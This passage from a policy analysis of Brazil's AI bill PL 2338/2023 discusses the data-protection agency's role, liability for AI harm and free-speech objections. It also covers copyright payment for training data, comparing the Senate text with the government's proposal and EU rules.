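But the new staff already have another law to enforce. On the day Lula made the ANPD an agency, he also signed a law on children's online safety and put the ANPD in charge of it, according to a timeline in a presentation by the agency's president (Ortunho Junior, 2025). The children's law took effect on 17 March 2026, one day before the decree that set the agency's new structure (Diário Oficial da União, *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026*, 2026).

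The AI bill would give the ANPD a third law to enforce, covering every part of the economy that lacks its own regulator. Leaving banks and hospitals to their own regulators reduces the ANPD's work. A new AI agency would have a clearer mission, but it would need years to recruit people, and many of its cases would involve personal data anyway. It would probably be better to keep the ANPD and have Congress fund AI posts there before the high-risk duties begin. If Congress doesn't, companies will wait longer for guidance, as will people for answers to their complaints.

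### Who would pay for harm

Some industry critics say the bill makes developers and deployers strictly and jointly liable. Strict liability means a victim need not prove fault, and joint liability means the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. On their reading, a shop could have to pay for a mistake in software it had merely bought.

This describes Pacheco's original bill better than the Senate text. The original imposed strict liability for high-risk and banned systems, though only in proportion to each company's part in the harm. The Senate dropped that rule. In Gomes's text, one article applies the Consumer Defence Code to harm to consumers, and another applies the Civil Code and special laws to other harm. Neither article creates a new form of strict or joint liability.

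Suppose an online shop buys a fraud filter, the filter wrongly marks a customer as a fraudster, and the shop cancels an order the customer has paid for. Even if Brazil rejected the bill, the shop could have to compensate the customer under the Consumer Defence Code of 1990. The code makes a company liable for defects in its service without proof of fault, and when several suppliers cause the harm, each is liable for all of it. The shop could then try to recover the money from the software company.

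A shop has more protection when it only resells a product. If an AI-controlled heater burns its buyer, the manufacturer or importer is normally liable, and the shop is liable mainly when nobody can identify them. If the heater doesn't work, the buyer can also claim against the shop.

Outside consumer law, liability usually depends on fault. If the shop's purchasing software wrongly rejected a wholesaler's bid, the wholesaler would normally have to show that the shop was negligent. The Civil Code makes an exception by imposing strict liability for activities that are risky by nature. The benefits agency could not avoid liability in either case by showing that it was not negligent, because the Constitution already makes the state strictly liable for harm its agents cause.

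Industry has a better argument about what the bill adds to these rules. In Civil Code cases, judges would have to consider how autonomous the system is and how much risk it carries. One judge could treat any high-risk system as a risky activity and apply strict liability, while another might require proof of fault for the same system. The column in Jornal Empresas & Negócios warns that a law meant to bring predictability could reduce it, which is a fair criticism on this point. Deputies could specify which high-risk uses, if any, carry strict liability.

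The bill also requires judges to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a clear disadvantage, or if the way the system works makes the case excessively hard to prove. Consumer law already lets judges do this, but the bill makes it compulsory and extends it beyond consumers.

Supporters reasonably reply that a job applicant cannot inspect the model that rejected her, while the employer can keep records and demand others from its supplier. Without the reversal of the burden of proof, companies would face the least legal risk when using the most opaque systems. The EU takes a similar approach. Its new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

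Reversing the burden of proof is harder on the shop, which might have to disprove a defect in software whose records it has never seen. Developers have to inform their customers only about high-risk systems, and a shoe shop's fraud filter is unlikely to be one. Requiring developers to hand over the relevant records when a customer faces a lawsuit would solve most of this problem without weakening the victim's position.

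### The free-speech objection

In the Senate, the opposition objected mainly to two parts of Gomes's drafts. One listed as high-risk the systems that large internet platforms use to select and recommend content. The other was the references to information integrity, which the bill defines as the result of an environment that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information.

The free-speech objection is that the bill would let a regulator whose directors the president nominates decide which information is reliable. Recommendation systems determine what millions of people see. On this argument, a regulator that can call a platform's ranking a danger to democracy, and suspend the system if the platform doesn't comply, can put pressure on lawful speech without ordering anyone to delete a post. According to a report published by Brasil de Fato, opposition leader Marcos Rogério said he feared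 the passages would harm freedom of expression.

The government defends the concept of information integrity. João Brant, secretary for digital policy in the president's communications office, told the special committee on 10 September 2025 that the UN, the OECD and the G20 had all adopted it, and he described it as an expression of the right to free speech and access to information (Câmara dos Deputados, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025). He also said the bill should not deal with disinformation, and that he expected the deputies to keep the Senate's choice to leave it out. Antônio Paulo da Silva Santos of the journalists' federation, Fenaj, called information integrity vital because AI systems present invented facts as true.

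International approval shows that the phrase wasn't invented in Brazil to silence the political right, but not that it is precise enough for a law with penalties. A G20 declaration can endorse accurate information without anyone having to decide whether a chatbot's answer about an election was accurate.

Gomes made concessions in two stages. On 3 December he took internet platforms off the high-risk list, saying the entry was too generic and the bill must never harm free expression. He still defended information integrity as a ground for adding new high-risk uses, but by 5 December he had removed that too.

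| Subject | Gomes's drafts | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' large-scale automated recommendation of content | High risk | Not on the list |
| Grounds for adding high-risk uses | Included "risk to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism" | That ground is gone, and ten others remain |
| Generative AI (Article 31 of the draft) | Before a commercial launch, developers had to identify, analyse and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, free expression and access to information | The whole article is gone |
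| Founding principles (Article 2) | Information integrity, as a means of strengthening free expression and other rights | The same |
| Rules on content moderation and recommendation | No special provision | Only a specific law may regulate them, where free expression is at stake (Article 77) |

The rule in the last row is the opposition's largest gain. Rogério had proposed such a rule, and Gomes rejected it on 3 December. Gomes then accepted one of Rogério's amendments in the last two days, almost certainly this one.

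Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, played down the deletions, saying that the deleted provision was rather confusing and that the principle was intact. André Fernandes, of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, said the deletions further weakened the bill, though he thought the effect might be small because information integrity remained among the bill's founding principles.

Digital-rights groups say the change to the high-risk list spared the large platforms. They have a point, because a platform now has only the basic duties for its recommendation system, while a school that uses AI to select students has the full set. Brasil de Fato reported that week that Google and Meta had both resisted the bill. But the opposition had its own reasons for wanting the change, and the companies' gain does not mean the free-speech concern was insincere.

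Deleting Article 31 went further than the free-speech objection required. The article also covered risks to fundamental rights and the environment, and it applied to all commercial generative AI, while the remaining duties to document tests and risks apply only to models with systemic risk. Deputies could restore the article without the words on information integrity and free expression, and the opposition would have little reason to complain.

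A founding principle can influence how judges and regulators interpret the rest of the law, but it gives companies no specific duty. The high-risk list offers a slightly better route to content control. Regulators could try to add recommendation systems to the list on the grounds that these systems harm children or mental health, two of the criteria that remain. Article 77 would then give the platforms a strong defence, and even a high-risk label would require assessments and records, not the removal of posts.

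The ban on systems meant to induce people to harm others, or to violate their fundamental rights, is too broad. A hostile regulator could try to use it against a chatbot built for political persuasion, but would have to prove that the developer intended the harm.

The duty to report serious incidents comes closer than anything else in the bill to a power over what an AI system says. In Gomes's text of 3 December, it covered serious violations of information integrity, free expression and the democratic process, and it let the sector regulator order measures to reverse or reduce the effects. Rogério asked Gomes to remove those words, and Gomes refused. They are not among the deletions that Brasil de Fato listed two days later. A regulator could use this power after a chatbot gave false answers about a candidate. Article 77 may not help, since a chatbot's own answers are not clearly moderation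 or recommendation. Deputies should limit the duty to harms that another law already defines, such as fraud or false information about how to vote.

The charge that the Senate text sets up a censorship system is therefore wrong, though the text does contain this one loose clause. Brazilian authorities already have stronger tools outside the bill. In June 2025 the Supreme Court widened platforms' liability for users' posts, so platforms must act on complaints about many kinds of illegal content without waiting for a court order. The electoral court also has its own rules on AI in campaigns. Voting down PL 2338/2023 would not change the Supreme Court's ruling or the electoral court's rules.

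The deputies may have to return to the subject because of deepfakes, which Brant said the bill does too little to stop. He suggested a ban on intimate images made without consent, a label showing whether the person portrayed had agreed, and some liability for companies whose systems generate criminal deepfakes of public figures or imitations of brands. He also asked for explicit protection of satire, parody and criticism. These proposals target conduct such as fraud and sexual abuse, which is easier to define than unreliable information. The liability rule is delicate because a company that fears paying for one criminal image of a politician may block every image of that politician, including satirical cartoons.

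## Copyright and payment for training data

Brazil's copyright law, Law 9.610 of 1998, contains no rule written for AI. It requires the right holder's prior and express permission to reproduce, adapt or otherwise use a protected work, unless an exception applies. No listed exception covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, which is a step in training a model. Brazil also has no equivalent of fair use, the American doctrine that lets courts excuse some unlicensed copying. The Superior Court of Justice has sometimes allowed uses outside the listed exceptions, but it considers whether a use competes with the work's normal sales or unreasonably harms the author.

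Suppose a songwriter in Recife transfers the rights to a song to a Brazilian publisher. An American company copies the song from a public website, trains a music generator on it in Virginia and sells subscriptions in Brazil. If the company had copied the song in Brazil, the publisher would have a strong claim under current law. Marcos Souza, the Ministry of Culture's secretary for copyright, told Congress's Social Communication Council on 3 August 2026 that unauthorised training breaks at least seven provisions of the law for each work, according to Senado Federal's transcript. He counted mining the work, converting it into tokens (the small units a model processes) and storing it in a database as separate violations.

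The count of seven violations is the ministry's own, and some of them occur only in certain cases. A company that copies an open web page, for instance, has not broken through any technical protection. But Sérgio Branco, a director of ITS Rio and a critic of the bill's payment rule, supported the basic claim. He told the same meeting that he found nothing in the law that permits training without authorisation.

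Brazilian courts have had few chances to rule on this issue. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI, but the two settled. Souza goes too far in calling the settlement a kind of confession, because companies also settle to save money or to keep access to a newspaper's articles.

### What the Senate text would change

The bill's copyright section, Articles 62 to 66, begins by requiring developers to publish an online summary of the protected works they use, subject to trade secret protection. A later regulation would set the level of detail. Branco argued that a complete list is impossible because many works, such as photographs, have no title. He proposed that developers name their datasets instead. A music publisher would not learn from those names whether a developer had used a particular song. A regulation could require developers to name their datasets and to answer right holders who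 ask about a specific work.

Article 63 lets research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries mine protected works to research and develop AI. They must have lawful access and no commercial purpose, copy no more than they need, and avoid competing with the originals. They must also store the copies securely and delete them when the work is done. Institutions linked to for-profit AI suppliers can't use the exception, so a company can't use a linked laboratory to collect its data.

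In earlier drafts, the exception also covered journalism. Luca Schirru, a copyright specialist at the research institute Ibict, asked in the slides for his talk, *Audiência Pública*, why the final version does not. He gave the example of Aos Fatos, a fact-checking project that scans social media for phrases common in false stories. Its software looks for patterns and does not produce articles that compete with the ones it analyses. Carla Egydio, who represents journalism organisations on the council, also wants journalism restored to the exception. Some right holders have asked deputies to delete Article 63, but its conditions already protect them well, and deputies could add journalism without weakening those conditions.

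For uses outside the exception, Article 64 lets right holders forbid developers to use their works, but it does not specify how. A publisher could put a notice on its website or write to every AI company, and a developer could claim not to have seen either. If the publisher objects only after training, the company may still owe damages, but the article does not require the company to retrain or withdraw the model.

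It is also unclear what happens when a right holder does nothing. *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023* (2025), a set of slides from the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais for the special committee, matched authors' constitutional rights with articles of the bill. It listed Article 64 for the right to refuse and Article 65 for payment, but no article for prior permission. The bill may replace the 1998 rule for AI, or the rule may still apply, in which case a company that trains without asking breaks the law even if it pays. The creative sectors had asked senators for consent as well as control and payment, in a letter published by the record companies' association, Pro-Música Brasil (2024). Deputies should state whether the 1998 rule still applies, because a company can't price a licence without knowing whether it needs one.

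### Who would pay, and whom

Article 65 requires any developer or deployer that uses protected works in mining, training or development to pay the right holders. Right holders can negotiate individually or through a collecting society, an association that licenses works and shares out the money, or let a company use their works for free. The payment must be reasonable and proportionate, and must take into account the company's size and how much the AI's output competes with the originals.

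The article sets no rate and names nobody to settle disputes. Interspace Music's *Angélique Kidjo First African Musician on Hollywood Walk of Fame* cites two lawyers, Priscila Akemi Beltrame and Luisa Roman, who warned in December 2024 that the payments would be hard to calculate. One song among millions has no obvious price, and the publisher of a single hit has little bargaining power against a large developer. An arbitrator with the power to set a default rate would help both sides.

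The duty to pay may also extend beyond training. For the copyright rules, Article 62 defines development to include the "application" of an AI system. A newspaper could therefore claim payment when a chatbot looks up one of its articles to answer a question, and might even seek that payment from a company that only deployed the chatbot. Souza acknowledged that the text is not very explicit about this stage.

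Only right holders who live in Brazil, or in a country that pays Brazilians on equivalent terms, could collect payment. An American label would get nothing unless the United States adopted a similar rule. This would keep money from flowing abroad, but it would make Brazilian songs more expensive to train on than American ones, so some developers may leave Brazilian music out. Other countries could object too, because the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, generally requires its members to treat foreign authors like their own.

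The Recife publisher meets the residence test but faces a bigger obstacle, because the copyright section does not expressly cover copying done in Virginia. Under the Berne Convention, as Branco explained, the law of the country where someone seeks protection governs the claim, so the publisher may have to sue in the United States under American law. The ministry asserted in its slides that a foreign company must respect Brazilian law if it wants to sell in Brazil. By August 2026, however, the government was proposing an amendment to make this explicit, which suggests that it no longer considers the Senate's wording sufficient.

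Even with the amendment, the publisher would find it difficult to prove that the company used the song, because the summary might not reveal it. Schirru also raised the problem of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one. The new model may depend heavily on human songs even if its developer never copied one.

### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine works they can lawfully access, even for profit, unless the right holder has expressly reserved the rights. For works online, the reservation must be readable by software. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions can mine works for scientific research, and right holders cannot opt out. The directive requires no payment, so a right holder who wants money has to opt out and then sell a licence.

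Under Brazil's bill, the Recife publisher would be entitled to payment even without opt-out code on its website, whereas a European publisher in the same position would have let developers train on the song for free. The EU has gone further on training abroad. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and according to the preamble, this applies wherever the training takes place.

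Brazilian officials think the European opt-out system works badly. Souza said that news publishers who opted out had lost their places in search results, and that this made others hesitate to opt out. Marina Pita, deputy secretary for digital policy in the president's communications office, called the system too complicated. Both were promoting the government's alternative, but the search problem is a weakness of any opt-out, including the Senate's, because a right to refuse is of little use to a newspaper that would lose readers by exercising it.

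### The case for payment

Musicians have been the most visible campaigners. On the day of the Senate vote, the singers Paula Lima, Marina Sena and Otto and the actor Paulo Betti were in a group that met the Senate's president to support the bill, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*. The campaigners argue that AI companies build a product from creative work, sell it in competition with the people who made that work, and pay them nothing. The ministry calls this the expropriation of one industry's wealth by another.

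Journalists make a similar argument. Santos, of the journalists' federation Fenaj, asked deputies in September 2025 for compulsory payment, full disclosure of training data and protection for jobs. According to the Câmara dos Deputados transcript, he cited a study by Fenaj and the labour research institute Dieese, which found that Brazilian journalism lost 10,982 formal jobs, or 18%, between 2013 and 2023. Most of that decade came before ChatGPT, so the figure is better evidence of the profession's existing weakness than of AI's effects.

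Souza gave more recent evidence. Citing a study for the European Parliament, he said that the share of Google searches in which people read the answer without clicking on a link rose from 56% in 2024 to almost 69% in May 2025. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it then cut 21% of its staff. These numbers support the claim that publishers are losing readers, but the Business Insider figures start two years before Google widely launched its AI summaries, so AI cannot explain the whole decline. The numbers also concern the answers people see, so a law that charged only for training would do little about that problem. Brazil's competition authority, Cade, has collected figures on the Brazilian market, but they are confidential.

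Pita warned that delay could destroy the creative industry, but she gave no figures to support this prediction. Her argument about bargaining power is stronger. When Napster spread music without permission around 2000, the record companies were powerful enough to win in court, whereas today the AI companies hold most of the power. The licences signed so far fit her argument. Most involve large media groups, as Schirru noted, and the terms are usually secret. O Estado de S. Paulo has a licence with OpenAI, but a local news site is unlikely to get one.

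Payment might not reach the people the campaign speaks for. Under the bill, it goes to rights holders, and the Recife songwriter no longer holds the rights. Branco pointed out that such authors could lose both the payment, which goes to someone else, and new commissions, because clients use AI instead. Pita replied that a publisher in better financial health will pay authors more for their work. That may be true for stars, but a songwriter who has already signed the rights away can't count on it.

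### Would payment drive training abroad?

Technology companies and some researchers argue that compulsory payment would push training out of Brazil. Branco argues that developers can train on lawfully accessible works in Europe, subject to opt-outs, and in the United States, where some courts have found that training is fair use. If Brazil charges for the same activity, developers will train elsewhere and sell the finished models to Brazilians. Authors would receive nothing, and Brazil would have no models of its own. Large companies could afford licences, so the rule would mainly hurt start-ups and non-profits.

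The legal part of this argument is sound as long as the bill does not cover training abroad. The economic part is a prediction, and Branco offered no figures on how much training takes place in Brazil or how many developers would leave. Neither he nor the ministry gave the council an estimate of what payment would cost or raise. The companies behind the largest models already train mostly outside Brazil, so local developers have the most to lose.

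Schirru and his colleagues compared research exceptions in copyright laws around the world and found Brazil's among the most restrictive. Many countries near the top of the Global Innovation Index had more open ones, but Schirru warned against reading this as cause and effect, since rich countries differ from Brazil in many other ways. He also cited studies finding that data mining makes up a smaller share of research where academics need permission for it. This indirect evidence is a good argument for Article 63 but a weaker one against charging a company that sells a music generator. Schirru himself supports payment by large commercial developers.

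American law is also less settled than Branco suggests. The ministry noted in 2025 that the US Copyright Office opposed a fair-use defence where AI output can replace human work. Souza added that a Munich court had just ruled for the German collecting society GEMA against the music generator Suno. A Brazilian start-up that moved abroad to avoid predictable payments for training data might therefore be sued there.

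### The proposals on the table

The government's proposal to the Chamber is meant to address both sides' concerns. Companies would have to pay right holders for any AI system on the Brazilian market, wherever they trained it, and individual creators could not waive or transfer their right to be paid. Collecting societies would have to represent individuals and small companies, while larger right holders could negotiate directly.

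| | Senate text | Government's proposal | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for commercial training | Compulsory, at a negotiated price | Compulsory, mostly through collecting societies | Only if the right holder opts out and sells a licence |
| Who receives it | Right holders | Right holders, with a protected right for individuals | Whoever sells the licence |
| Training abroad | Not addressed | Covered if the system is sold in Brazil | Developers must have a policy for respecting opt-outs |
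| Retaliation for opting out | Not addressed | Banned | No specific ban in the directive |

Under this plan the Recife songwriter would be paid despite having sold the rights, and the company would gain nothing by training in Virginia. The ministry has also suggested requiring payment only for training generative AI, which would exempt a hospital's diagnostic tool. Another of its suggestions is a tax credit for what developers spend on content, which would ease the burden on start-ups at the taxpayer's expense.

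The ministry should drop the part of the plan that would require businesses to get a licence when they use AI output commercially. If a bakery generates a jingle that resembles no particular song, it is hard to see whose permission it needs, or why it should pay when the developer has already paid for the training data.

Branco would keep text and data mining of lawfully accessible works free, with opt-outs and licences for the rest, and scale any payment to the company's size. The Senate text already makes size a factor in the price but exempts nobody. Exempting small developers would address much of his concern about start-ups.

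Schirru proposes a levy on large commercial generative AI systems to fund public computing, cultural programmes and a basic income for creative workers. The levy would reach people whom licences miss, and nobody would have to trace how a model used a particular song. But it would need a separate law. Souza fears that companies would complain of paying twice and persuade Congress to drop copyright payments and keep only the levy, which he expects to be low. He believes that dropping copyright payments would be unconstitutional, but this is less certain than he suggests, because the 1998 copyright law already allows some uses without payment.

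### The effort to cut the section

In July 2026, Silvia Gandelman, who chairs the copyright commission of the Brazilian Bar Institute (IAB), warned in *Indicação 76/2026* that the Chamber was discussing whether to remove all or part of the bill's copyright section (Gandelman, 2026). Her motion asked the institute to refer the matter to that commission for study, and the institute had not yet taken a position. She named no deputy and cited no draft, and Ribeiro's report is still outstanding, so it is impossible to tell how much support removal has.

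The council's August debate showed why the section is vulnerable. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) said the speakers wanted to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation. This summary is accurate but doesn't reflect their disagreement about payment, which Egydio thought was perhaps the main obstacle. Disclosure and the research exception have much wider support, and deputies could keep both even if they can't agree on payment.

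Gandelman wrote that removing the section would take protection away from right holders. They would lose the disclosure rule and a clear claim to payment, but the 1998 law would still require permission for copying in Brazil. Local developers and universities could still be sued, and universities would lose their new exception. A foreign company that trains its models in Virginia would benefit most, because the current law is hardest to apply to it.

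Egydio described the decision as a choice between Congress and the courts. Souza said many right holders have held off suing while they wait for the bill, so if deputies delete the section, judges will probably have to answer the same questions case by case.
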